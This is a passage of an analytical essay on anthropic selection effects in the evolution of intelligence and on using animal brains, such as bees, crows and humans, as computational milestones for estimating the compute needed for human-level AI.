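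The Neanderthals are the best-documented loss. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), they probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago. Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation, which can be combined:

- **Climate.** *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates how much land had a suitable climate. The area was shrinking as the Neanderthals vanished, but it had been about as small 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived each time. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* is an obvious difference.
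- **Small populations.** Scattered groups can die out through bad luck or inbreeding. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) suggests that Neanderthals may have been confined to regions that were getting worse, and cut off from both better land and one another.
- **Competition.** Two species that live in the same way in the same place tend not to coexist for long. Nobody has established that the two fought, but humans may have occupied the best land.
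- **Interbreeding.** A small but steady flow of immigrants can dissolve a population without killing anyone. If 1% of the parents in each generation were newcomers, local ancestry would fall by half in 69 generations, or about 1,700 years.

The climate record makes it hard to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without humans, but it can't show whether humans outcompeted them, absorbed them or finished off a population that was already failing.

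### Why observers might expect to be alone

If a species with human abilities usually removes its nearest rivals, by whatever means, then human intelligence is subject to the same priority effect as other single-origin traits. In that case, we can infer little about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve from the fact that we are the only surviving species with it.

A simple model shows how little. Let $\tau$ be the time the first such species takes to close off the niche, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which other lineages would reach the same level if left alone. The chance that none of them gets there in time is

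$$e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 100,000 years. If another lineage would reach human-level intelligence once in a million years on average, which is very easy by evolutionary standards, the first species to reach it is still alone about 90% of the time. If another lineage would need a trillion years, the first species is practically always alone. Finding no equals therefore favours the trillion-year hypothesis by a factor of only 1.1.

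The model explains why no rival arose after humans did, but not why no animal evolved human-level intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years before, when no species that intelligent existed to prevent it.

How well the Neanderthals support the model depends on how capable they were. If they had nearly all the abilities that humans had, then two lineages came close to the threshold within a short time of each other and one of them soon vanished, as the model would predict. But they shared most of their evolutionary history with us, so they can only show that the last steps toward human intelligence were easy.

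### What extinction leaves unexplained

Including the extinct hominins fills the gap between the living species, but it doesn't change how long the evolution between them took. The ten species in the made-up example could have evolved over a hundred million years or over one million, and removing eight of them would have left the same gap. In the real record, most of the change happened in a short time. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) finds that australopiths had brains about as large as expected for apes their size, and that the steep rise began with *Homo* around 2.5 million years ago. By then, more than half of the time since the split from chimpanzees had passed with little change in relative brain size.

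Human brain size didn't have to evolve unusually fast. Gingerich estimates that average brain volume rose by about 13 standard deviations in 3.2 million years, measured against the variation among people today. He infers that it typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about as much as other traits measured in living animals. Nearly all of these changes cancelled out. If they had all been increases, the whole rise would have taken about 90 generations, or little more than 2,000 years, which is over a thousand times faster than the actual long-term rate.

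Hominin brains kept growing, with interruptions, for some two million years, which is unusually long for a trend in one direction. Such trends are generally thought to be rare or to last less than about 10,000 years. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences in which a directional trend was the best description of only 5%, or 13% with a more sensitive method. They think a trend can last as long as the hominin one did if a lineage's own success keeps making its problems harder, as it might for hunters who use up the largest prey. If they are right, selection could have sustained the growth without a run of luck.

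Brain size is only a rough guide to what a brain could do. A skull doesn't show how densely the neurons were packed or how they were connected. Even the volume can be uncertain. One skull from Java measured 870 ml by one method and 959 ml by another. Stone tools are more direct evidence of behaviour, and changes in them mostly don't coincide with increases in brain size. Hominins were making stone tools, which no ape does today, before 2.6 million years ago, but the brains of australopiths did not grow afterwards. Handaxes appeared between 1.8 and 1.6 million years ago, and for the next million years toolmakers did little more than refine them. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters first appear in the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, the one case where new behaviour and a larger brain arrived at roughly the same time.

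The latest change, the appearance of symbolic thought, corresponds least to brain size. Tattersall and colleagues date our species to about 230,000 years ago and the first good signs of symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago. They think people invented language quite suddenly, long after their brains had become capable of it. Since the last ice age, average brain volume has fallen by about 11%.

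If language arrived abruptly, a species halfway between chimpanzees and humans in brain volume need not have been halfway in ability. Surviving Neanderthals would close the gap in the table of brain volumes, but if they lacked language, there would still be a wide gap between their abilities and those of humans. Many researchers doubt that language arrived abruptly, and bones and stone tools are poor evidence for either side because speech doesn't fossilize.

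## Intelligent animals outside the human line

Neanderthals shared almost all of their evolutionary history with us, so they are evidence only about the last steps towards human intelligence. Octopuses, crows and elephants split from our line much earlier and gained any later abilities separately. Observers can exist only if their own ancestors had nervous systems, but people would be here to study octopuses even if octopuses had never become intelligent.

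Echolocation was good evidence in Shulman and Bostrom's example for the same reason. The example compares the hypothesis that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers to the hypothesis that it evolves on 1% of them. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 100. This calculation treats Earth as a random draw from the planets with observers, which fits SSA if the reference class is intelligent beings and those planets have similar populations. SIA gives the same answer because both hypotheses imply the same number of observers, so SIA doesn't change their odds before echolocation on Earth is taken into account.

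A trait outside our ancestry can still depend on something inside it. Let $s$ be the chance that a planet gets everything humans and octopuses both inherited, such as neurons. Given all that, let $q$ be the chance that an octopus-like brain evolves, and $h$ the chance that observers evolve in some other lineage. If $q$ and $h$ are otherwise independent, then

$$P(\text{octopus} \mid \text{observers}) = \frac{s\,q\,h}{s\,h} = q.$$

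The shared factor $s$, the probability of the evolutionary steps before the lineages split, cancels. Clever octopuses are evidence that $q$, the probability of intelligence evolving after the split, is not tiny, but we would see the same animals whether $s$ were one half or $10^{-1000}$. Sarma and colleagues describe the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence, but it is unbiased only about what happened after the lineages split.

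### When the lineages split

The date of the split between the octopus line and ours is uncertain by about 100 million years. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates the last common ancestor of all animals with a left and a right side to between 582 and 569 million years ago. That ancestor lived at or just before the split. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) get central estimates of 667 to 705 million years ago.

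Both studies use molecular clocks, which need a maximum age for animals, a date when they had not yet evolved. Some researchers take that date from Chinese rocks about 600 million years old, which preserve soft-bodied organisms well but contain no definite animals. Lole Durbin and colleagues studied similar fossils in Mongolian rocks that are no more than 550 million years old. Those rocks contain no animals either, although animals certainly existed by then. The lack of animals in the Chinese rocks is therefore poor evidence that animals had not yet evolved, which favours the older dates.

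| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor already had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | Roughly 570 to 700 million years ago | Neurons and a very simple nervous system |
| Crow | About 320 million years ago | A vertebrate brain, but nothing like a crow's or an ape's |
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | A small mammal's brain, including a neocortex |

The octopus shares the least evolutionary history with humans, so its intelligence can provide evidence about the longest stretch of evolution. The elephant is the weakest case because its lineage started with the same kind of brain as our own ancestors.

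### What the animals can do

*Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward* (Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to show that an invertebrate can learn to find hidden prey with a mirror. The researchers trained three octopuses with a live crab visible only as a reflection. Each octopus went to the mirror at first and took 10 to 12 trials to learn to go straight to the crab. In the test, an octopus sat in a chamber facing a mirror while a projector showed a virtual crab on the wall behind it, to the left or the right. To earn a real crab, the octopus had to turn away from the reflection and go to the correct side of the back wall.

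The octopuses chose correctly in 22 of the 30 trials in which they picked a side without touching the mirror. Random guessing would produce a result at least this good less than 1% of the time. In 13 of those 22 trials, they climbed over the side of the chamber towards a place they could not see. Kieseler and colleagues think this suggests a mental map of the tank, but they acknowledge that the animals may simply have learned to associate each side of the mirror with a side of the tank. The sample of three animals is also very small.

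Other evidence about octopuses is uneven. The *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring intelligent behaviour across species calls much of the older work anecdotal. It also notes that octopuses fail some experimental tasks, perhaps because the tasks suit animals more like us. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, only three of nine octopuses learned to unscrew a cap to reach a shrimp, though all three then played with the cap. Jones reports in *Cuttlefish Delay Gratification, a Sign of Smarts* that cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, waited up to 130 seconds for a preferred food.

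Crows are a stronger example. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty, who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive one another to protect hidden food. New Caledonian crows also select tools they will need later, although researchers still dispute whether the birds are picturing a future need. Shulman and Bostrom also rely on a 2009 review that judged elephants comparable to the non-human great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number, empathy and success in the mirror test of self-recognition.

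The argument doesn't require agreement about what goes on in the animals' minds. Even on the more sceptical accounts, these animals learn and solve problems in ways that a tiny worm cannot.

### Did birds and mammals build their circuits separately?

A crow's brain looks very different from an ape's. Mammals have a *neocortex*, an outer sheet of neurons in six layers, which people long thought was essential for advanced thinking. Birds instead have clusters of neurons, including a region called the *dorsal ventricular ridge*. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in this region resembled those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo.

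The dispute matters for the selection effect. If crows and humans inherited the circuits from a common ancestor, the circuits could have been a fluke that benefited both. If the circuits arose separately, they were probably not so hard to evolve.

*Science* published three studies on the question in February 2025. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in chick embryos and compared the results with mice and geckos. In all three animals, the sensory circuit has one group of neurons that receives input, another that combines it and another that sends the result elsewhere. The neurons that receive input form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but form after other neurons in the mouse neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately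 but came to work in much the same way.

The other two studies show how much the animals had in common from the start. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that most types of inhibitory neuron in birds also occur in reptiles and mammals. These neurons dampen the activity of other neurons. The excitatory types have diverged, except in the hippocampal regions. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. By this measure, some excitatory neurons in birds still resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

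Specialists still disagree about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits or evolved them separately. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thinks Puelles was right, while the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better. Birds and mammals probably evolved the circuits separately, using some inherited parts. If so, it seems doubtful that the wiring arose by luck, though the inhibitory neurons may have.

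The evidence for separate evolution comes from chickens, mice and geckos, which are not known for their intelligence, and it mostly concerns circuits that process sensory information. It doesn't explain how crows make hooked tools. Geckos have a circuit that develops like the one in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but they don't make tools. So even if Karten was right about where the circuits came from, most of what makes crows intelligent evolved later.

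### Luck that every lineage inherited

Octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with humans. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, although some biologists suspect that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. If nervous systems did evolve only once, neurons could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but the models may miss something subtle that matters.

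Other lucky traits inherited from a common ancestor would be harder to notice. Eyes evolved dozens of times, in forms as different as those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies, but all these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and the animals build them with some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Eyes may be easy to evolve only for animals that start with opsins and PAX6. Similarly, the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had some obscure feature that did nothing remarkable at the time but later made large, clever brains possible. Shulman's slides list as one of the main possibilities that the ancestral brain happened to be easy to extend, and that observers exist only on planets where this happened.

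A favourable planet could also have helped every lineage at once, though luck of that kind would not make intelligence hard to program.

Animal brains may also be of a kind that can't develop into a human-level one. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods don't carry over easily to other tasks. Octopus brains may be similar. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as largely solitary, short-lived animals that breed only once. Such an animal has little opportunity to learn from its elders, however clever it is.

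Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity of which different lineages have gained different amounts. They argue that an animal's thinking depends on its body and senses, and point out that researchers ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether humans are wingless crows. If they are right, an octopus does not have a smaller amount of what humans have, and its abilities show only that evolution readily produces flexible behaviour of some kind. That is a reason to give the evidence less weight but not to discard it, since human intelligence also evolved from the flexible behaviour of some earlier animal.

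### How many separate successes?

Counting intelligent lineages as independent cases can exaggerate the evidence. Lineweaver (2007) argues in *Paleontological Tests* that animals said to have evolved eyes independently had been separate for only about 500 million of life's 4 billion years, or 12% of their history. Before that, they shared the same ancestors. They inherited the same genetic switches, so it is unsurprising that evolution sometimes flipped the same ones. He applies the same argument to big brains in dolphins and humans, whose last common ancestor already had a head, a small brain and genes for adjusting that brain that had evolved over about 500 million years.

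How much this matters depends on what the lineages shared. Suppose one hypothesis makes clever animals practically certain to evolve in each of three lineages, and another gives each lineage a 1% chance. If the lineages are independent, success in all three favours the first hypothesis by a factor of $100^3$, or a million. If instead 1% of planets with observers have some feature that makes all three succeed, the factor is only 100. If observers need that feature too, every planet with observers has it, and the factor is 1.

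The extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago might be such a shared cause. Old charts of fossil brains show relative brain size staying low while dinosaurs dominated the land, then rising in several groups afterwards. Perhaps dinosaurs kept other animals' brains small, and an asteroid of just the right size removed that limit for the ancestors of elephants, crows and humans at the same time.

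The same charts count against the simplest version of this idea. In one that Lineweaver adapted from the work of Harry Jerison, who measured fossil skulls, relative brain size rose in birds, dolphins, and hoofed and carnivorous mammals, but stayed about the same in insectivores. The dolphins' group acquired its large brains between about 60 and 20 million years ago, not immediately after the extinction. The extinction may have given some groups an opportunity, but it did not enlarge brains by itself. It also doesn't obviously explain the intelligence of octopuses, which live in the sea and whose soft brains leave almost no fossils.

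Even if the asteroid was essential, it was planetary luck. It would mean that fewer planets have clever animals, or people, but it wouldn't imply that brains are hard to design. Lineweaver's objection is strongest against extrapolating to aliens, who share none of our genes. Most of it can be accepted without changing the answer to how hard it is to get from simple nervous systems to those of clever animals, which starts with simple nervous systems already in place.

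### Why only one species builds telescopes

Only one living species does science, and biologists have drawn opposite conclusions from that fact. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans were a quirky product of one history and that we should not expect anything like them elsewhere. Extinct species never evolve again, and he saw no reason to make an exception for humanoids.

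Ernst Mayr made a similar case in the 1990s against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had written that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that most living things had survived without intelligence. Of more than 28 animal phyla, he saw intelligence in one, the group that includes vertebrates, and, with some doubt, in octopuses and their relatives. Among vertebrates, he thought only primates had reached high intelligence.

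Lineweaver adds that we notice a trend towards big brains because we have them. If elephants plotted the length of noses relative to bodies, their own ancestors would show a splendid upward trend, while most other animals' noses stayed about the same. He also points out that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without building a radio telescope. (They have no hands, which can't help.)

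Sagan, by contrast, argued that there may be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely but with a substantial combined probability. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many cases of convergence, such as sabre teeth in both marsupial and placental mammals. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reports his view that human-like intelligence is both predictable and probable. The paper contrasts this with Nick Lane's view that the merger of microbes that produced complex cells was extremely unlikely. Both could be right if intelligence is probable only on planets that already have complex cells.

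Mayr's count shows that cleverness is rare per lineage, but a planet has a great many lineages. Suppose clever animals evolve outside the observers' own line $m$ times on average on a planet like ours, with the number varying at random from planet to planet. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of three or more is

$$1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right),$$

which is only 5% when $m$ is 0.82. If octopuses, crows and elephants count as three separate successes, $m$ is therefore probably higher than that, and at least one clever lineage should appear on more than half of such planets. Mayr's evidence is compatible with this. The calculation concerns crow-like abilities, though, and Mayr was arguing about human ones.

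Dolphins' failure to reach human-level intelligence is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve. If a dolphin-like lineage has a constant chance of reaching the human level over time, 20 million years without success makes an expected wait of less than about 7 million years unlikely. Ten such lineages without success would raise that limit to about 67 million years each, but at that rate one of the ten would still succeed about every 7 million years on average. The record is just as compatible with an expected wait of a trillion years. The absence of rivals since humans appeared adds almost no evidence, because humans may have prevented them from evolving.

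Simpson, Mayr and Lineweaver are right that nothing in the record shows a general drive towards human intelligence, and Conway Morris is right that evolution often produces the same solutions more than once. The examples of convergence stop at about the level of a crow, an elephant or an ape. They are good evidence that evolution can reach that level from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck, provided that the worm-like ancestor's nervous system was not itself unusual. They don't rule out a hard step before that ancestor, or another between clever animals and people.

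## Animal abilities as milestones for AI

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Suppose engineers built a machine that did some task exactly as well as a bee, and knew how much computation the machine and the bee each used. They could use the ratio between the two to estimate how much computation a machine needs to match a person.

Let $B$ be the computation per second in an animal's brain, and $A$ the computation per second of an AI system that performs equally well. The exchange rate is $r = A/B$. If it stays about the same from one species to the next, then

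$$A_{\text{human}} \approx r \times B_{\text{human}}.$$

The gap between bees and humans can also be expressed in years of hardware progress. Humans have about 86,000 times as many neurons as bees, or nearly five factors of ten. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, developers who had just matched a bee would wait about 33 years for hardware that could match a human, or less if they spent more on each system.

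The single-case problem is smaller here because researchers can compare many species. Each species they can match against a machine gives another estimate of $r$, and if the estimates agree, that is some reason to expect the next one to agree too. The selection effect is also smaller, as it was for octopuses and crows, because most of these animals are not human ancestors.

The method also assumes less than the feasibility argument does. It estimates how much computation a finished system needs to run, and the size of the human brain doesn't depend on how improbable its evolution was. That improbability does matter for how hard the design is to find, so if evolution found ours by a fluke, engineers could have a powerful enough computer without knowing what program to run on it.

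### From roundworm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Human count divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 280 million |
| Leech | 10,000 | 8.6 million |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 | 860,000 |
| Ant | 250,000 | 340,000 |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 86,000 |
| Frog | 16 million | 5,400 |
| Mouse | 71 million | 1,200 |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 280 |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 38 |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 9 |
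| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 250 billion | 0.3 |

Even the human neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody has properly justified the figure of 86 billion and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. That uncertainty is small compared with the errors from converting neurons into computation.

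The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a shorter ladder, which runs from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with each step requiring roughly ten times as much computation as the one before. Six such steps would multiply computation by a million, but if neuron counts are a good guide to computation, the average step from bee to human is closer to a factor of seven. The last step is smaller still if it starts from chimpanzees, which have a third as many neurons as people.

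Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood fairly well what it does. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

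instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ for a whole person. He put an insect at $10^6$.

Moravec puts a factor of 100 million between insects and people, about a thousand times the ratio of human to bee neuron counts. Two forecasters, one using Moravec's scale and the other using neuron counts, could therefore agree that a machine had just matched an insect but disagree by a factor of a thousand about how far it was from matching a person.

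Moravec also used his ladder to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became much cheaper, but research budgets fell just as fast. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers to ten-thousand-dollar workstations, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second, "barely insect power". By 1997 they had a hundred times that speed, and machines were reading text and recognising speech. In a published exchange of comments, Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whether one could therefore speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He meant this as an objection, but the companies that later made the fastest progress did concentrate enormous computing power in a few projects.

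### Converting a bee into a machine

Neurons don't literally perform arithmetic, so Eleni Shor, then an intern at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would reproduce what a honeybee's brain can do. Most of that computation goes to passing signals across synapses, the connections between neurons, and working out when each neuron should fire.

A bee has about a billion synapses. Shor assumed that bee neurons work like human ones and took the other figures from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the human brain. Each synapse carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to process. Computing when each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second. The table combines these ranges.

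| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses (FLOP per second) | $10^8$ | $3 \times 10^9$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Firing decisions (FLOP per second) | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Whole brain (FLOP per second) | $2 \times 10^8$ | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Weights in a network of that scale | 10 million | 650 million | 55 billion |

The last row also converts computation into weights, the adjustable numbers in which an artificial neural network stores what it has learned. A network typically uses about two FLOP per weight each time it runs, and the row assumes that it runs ten times per second. A network that ran once per second could have ten times as many weights for the same computation, so "bee-sized AI" could mean a small image classifier or a fairly large language model.

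The range gets wider if one doubts Carlsmith's figures. Shulman and Bostrom report that extremely simple models of a neuron use about 1,000 FLOP per second, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour uses about 1.2 million. More detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple ones. A bee's brain could then be equivalent to anything from $10^6$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP per second. Moravec's estimate for an insect is at the very bottom of this range, which is why his ladder is so long.

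### Bees and machines on the same task

To estimate $r$, one also needs a task that researchers have given to both an animal and a machine. Shor chose the task of learning to sort pictures from very few examples, and relied on a bee experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then saw four more pictures, one of which matched the sample and led to sugar solution. Training took three days and about 80 rewarded visits per bee, and the correct picture was always identical to the sample.

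The experimenters then changed the pictures so that the correct one matched the sample only in type (star-shaped flower, round flower, plant stem or landscape). The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although nobody had trained them to sort by type. They had done no better with exact matches. Shor attributes their limited accuracy to their eyesight, because from where they chose, they saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

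Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. Given one example of each of five categories, it correctly sorted 73% of new 32-by-32-pixel pictures. By a rough calculation, the bees' 60% accuracy with four choices is equivalent to about 55% with five, though the bees' pictures were probably a little harder to tell apart.

About a third of the bee's brain seems to handle this kind of learning, and Shor guessed that a choice takes five seconds. That comes to $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per picture, compared with an estimated $2 \times 10^7$ for the classifier. The classifier did slightly better with a thousandth of the computation, so $r$ is about 1/1,000.

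However, the figure for the classifier looks too low. Shor scaled it from a different network, adjusting for depth and picture size, but the network Lee and colleagues used is much wider, with up to 640 channels in a layer. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives about $10^9$ FLOP per picture, which makes $r$ about 1/20. A summary written for the *Alignment Newsletter* and posted under Shor's article also gives a factor of twenty, but as a self-described wild guess, based on the view that the comparison was unfair to the bees.

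The comparison was unfair to the bees. A bee's brain also has to control flight, find the way home and do everything else a bee does, whereas the classifier only sorts pictures and was optimised by its designers for exactly this kind of test. The bees also needed far fewer examples before they could do the task at all, although evolution may have given them a head start with flowers.

Inherited knowledge can't be the whole reason insects learn quickly. *MothNet*, a computer model of the part of a moth's nervous system that learns smells, learned to read handwritten digits from one to ten examples of each. According to *Putting a bug in ML* (2018), it beat standard methods of the time, including ordinary neural networks, with so few examples. Moths inherit no knowledge of digits, so the advantage presumably came from how the circuit learns.

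Carlsmith's range for the human brain is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. A machine would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{14}$ if $r$ is 1/1,000, and fifty times as much if $r$ is 1/20. When Shor put 1/1,000 into Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, the median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor didn't trust the value enough to accept the whole shift and suggested 2045.

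### Elephants and pilot whales

African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but people don't consider them three times as intelligent. The usual response is to count only neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a separate region at the back. Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* gives elephants about 5 billion cortical neurons and humans about 15 billion.

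Neuron counts also explain why birds are so clever for their size. Birds can pack up to 200,000 neurons into a milligram of brain, compared with about 25,000 in humans and 7,000 in elephants, so a small crow can have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. The research group AI Impacts asked people to rate the intelligence of sets of behaviour without telling them which animals were involved, and birds scored about as high as primates with similar numbers of neurons. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (2025) also reports that the number of cortical neurons predicts animal intelligence better than brain size does, with or without an adjustment for body size.

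But pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the usual human figure. Perhaps the whales' signals travel too slowly, or perhaps the count is wrong. Such counts vary a good deal even for people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion for the human cortex. It is also a little suspicious to switch to cortical neurons after noticing that elephants have the most neurons in total. Insects and octopuses have no cortex, so a scale based on cortical neurons lacks the lower levels, which are the ones researchers have tried to compare with machines.

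### What "dog-level AI" would mean

The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris have suggested calling a neural network dog-level if it could replace the brain in a dog's body and do about as well as the dog. This definition is clear enough, but nobody can run the test. They also pointed out that such a network might be superhuman at many things in other surroundings. Dogs only use their brains to live as dogs, so nobody knows what the same amount of computation could do if someone trained it from the start to trade shares or write software.

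Other people call a system "dog-level" if it uses as much computation as a dog's brain, or if it seems about as impressive as a dog. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the other, and using the second to confirm the first is risky when the person judging how impressive the system seems already knows how big it is.

Real tests have a similar difficulty. Evolution may already have supplied much of the answer to a task that resembles what an animal evolved to do, while on other tasks the animal may use its brain very inefficiently. Arithmetic is an extreme case of this inefficiency. Shor estimates that a person uses a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer to add two numbers, but that ratio doesn't show how much computation a machine would need to replace a person.

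Moravec got a more reassuring figure from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 1/30 of the computing power he estimated for a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the result as support for the scale. He would probably have found 1/10 or 1/300 plausible too, so the support is weak. Across these examples, $r$ runs from about 1/20 to less than one in a quadrillion. It depends much more on the task than on the animal, so a value measured on bees is a poor guide to the value for people.

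### The top rung

Even if the exchange rate were stable for earlier steps, it might not hold for the step from apes to humans. If that step needed a rare design, such as the right basis for language, a machine could match a bee, a mouse and then a chimpanzee even though its makers had not found what human intelligence requires. The selection effect and the single-case problem both apply to this step too.

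The ladder could also mislead in the other direction. In his slides, Shulman raises the possibility that if the hard steps came early in evolution, mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI would give little warning before human-level AI. Chimpanzees have only a third as many neurons as people. If hardware improves tenfold every 6.7 years, it closes that gap in about three years.

### The order in which abilities arrived

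If AI had passed the animal milestones in order, it would have become as capable as a rat, then a crow, then an ape, before it could do mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems and finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and no nonhuman animal can do either.

Robots have improved too, but less evenly. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and in 2023 an autonomous drone beat human champions in races around a marked course. In these kinds of navigation, machines compare well with animals. They are further behind in dexterity. A rat can climb, dig, forage and build a nest in a place it has never seen, and no publicly demonstrated robot has that range of physical skill. Moravec had expected that by 2010 robots would have roughly a lizard's abilities and be able to dust, deliver packages and take out the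 rubbish. He expected human-level robots by 2040.

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he had also said that the founders of AI made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what makes people clever is unconscious and rests on trillions of operations per second and a vast store of knowledge. He wanted robots to retrace the evolution of the brain from the bottom up. He was wrong about the order, since the developers of language models began near the surface, with what people had written down. But they also supplied the computation and knowledge that he said were missing, and he was largely right that these were needed.

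Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. He predicted that cheap machines would have the power of a human brain in the 2020s, and consumer graphics cards of that decade do perform around $10^{14}$ operations per second. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, also falls within Carlsmith's range for a human brain, though near the bottom. It has 405 billion weights, so at 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second it uses about $4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second. Falling within that range is easy because it covers a factor of 10,000. Still, machines did not start doing distinctively human work with the computing power of a worm's brain, nor did they need a million times that of a human brain.

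So the ladder has been more useful as a rough guide to computation than for predicting when AI would gain particular abilities. Machine mathematicians arrived around 2025, before any robot could match a rat. Someone who extrapolated from the robots of 2015 could have wrongly concluded that machine mathematicians were still several rungs away. It would also be a mistake to assume that a system can do what a rat does because it can prove theorems.

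The most likely reason for the odd order is that people have written down a great deal of mathematics and software, and a computer can often check the results. Physical skills, such as how a four-legged animal climbs, haven't been written down in the same way, so machines have to learn them from sensors, simulations and practice. Animals remain a sensible standard of comparison for these skills.

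## Correcting estimates of evolution's computation for luck

Comparing a bee with a machine helps to estimate how much computation a mind needs to run, but finding the design for one may take far more. Several people have therefore estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, and have used the total as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to build human-level AI. On this view, engineers who could do no better than imitate natural selection should still succeed once they had used as much computation as it did. But the total covers only the search on Earth, which succeeded, and nobody knows how many searches failed elsewhere.

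### How much computation evolution did

Shulman and Bostrom made their estimate to test whether computers would soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection. They left out everything before nervous systems, because a programmer with an electricity supply doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They also counted neurons instead of organisms, because testing each variant usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a mind probably means simulating its brain as it develops and learns.

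Insects dominate the count. If all $10^{19}$ of them had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is generous, they would have $10^{24}$ between them. Shulman and Bostrom added a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run that many neurons a billion times faster than life:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c \ \text{ FLOP per second},$$

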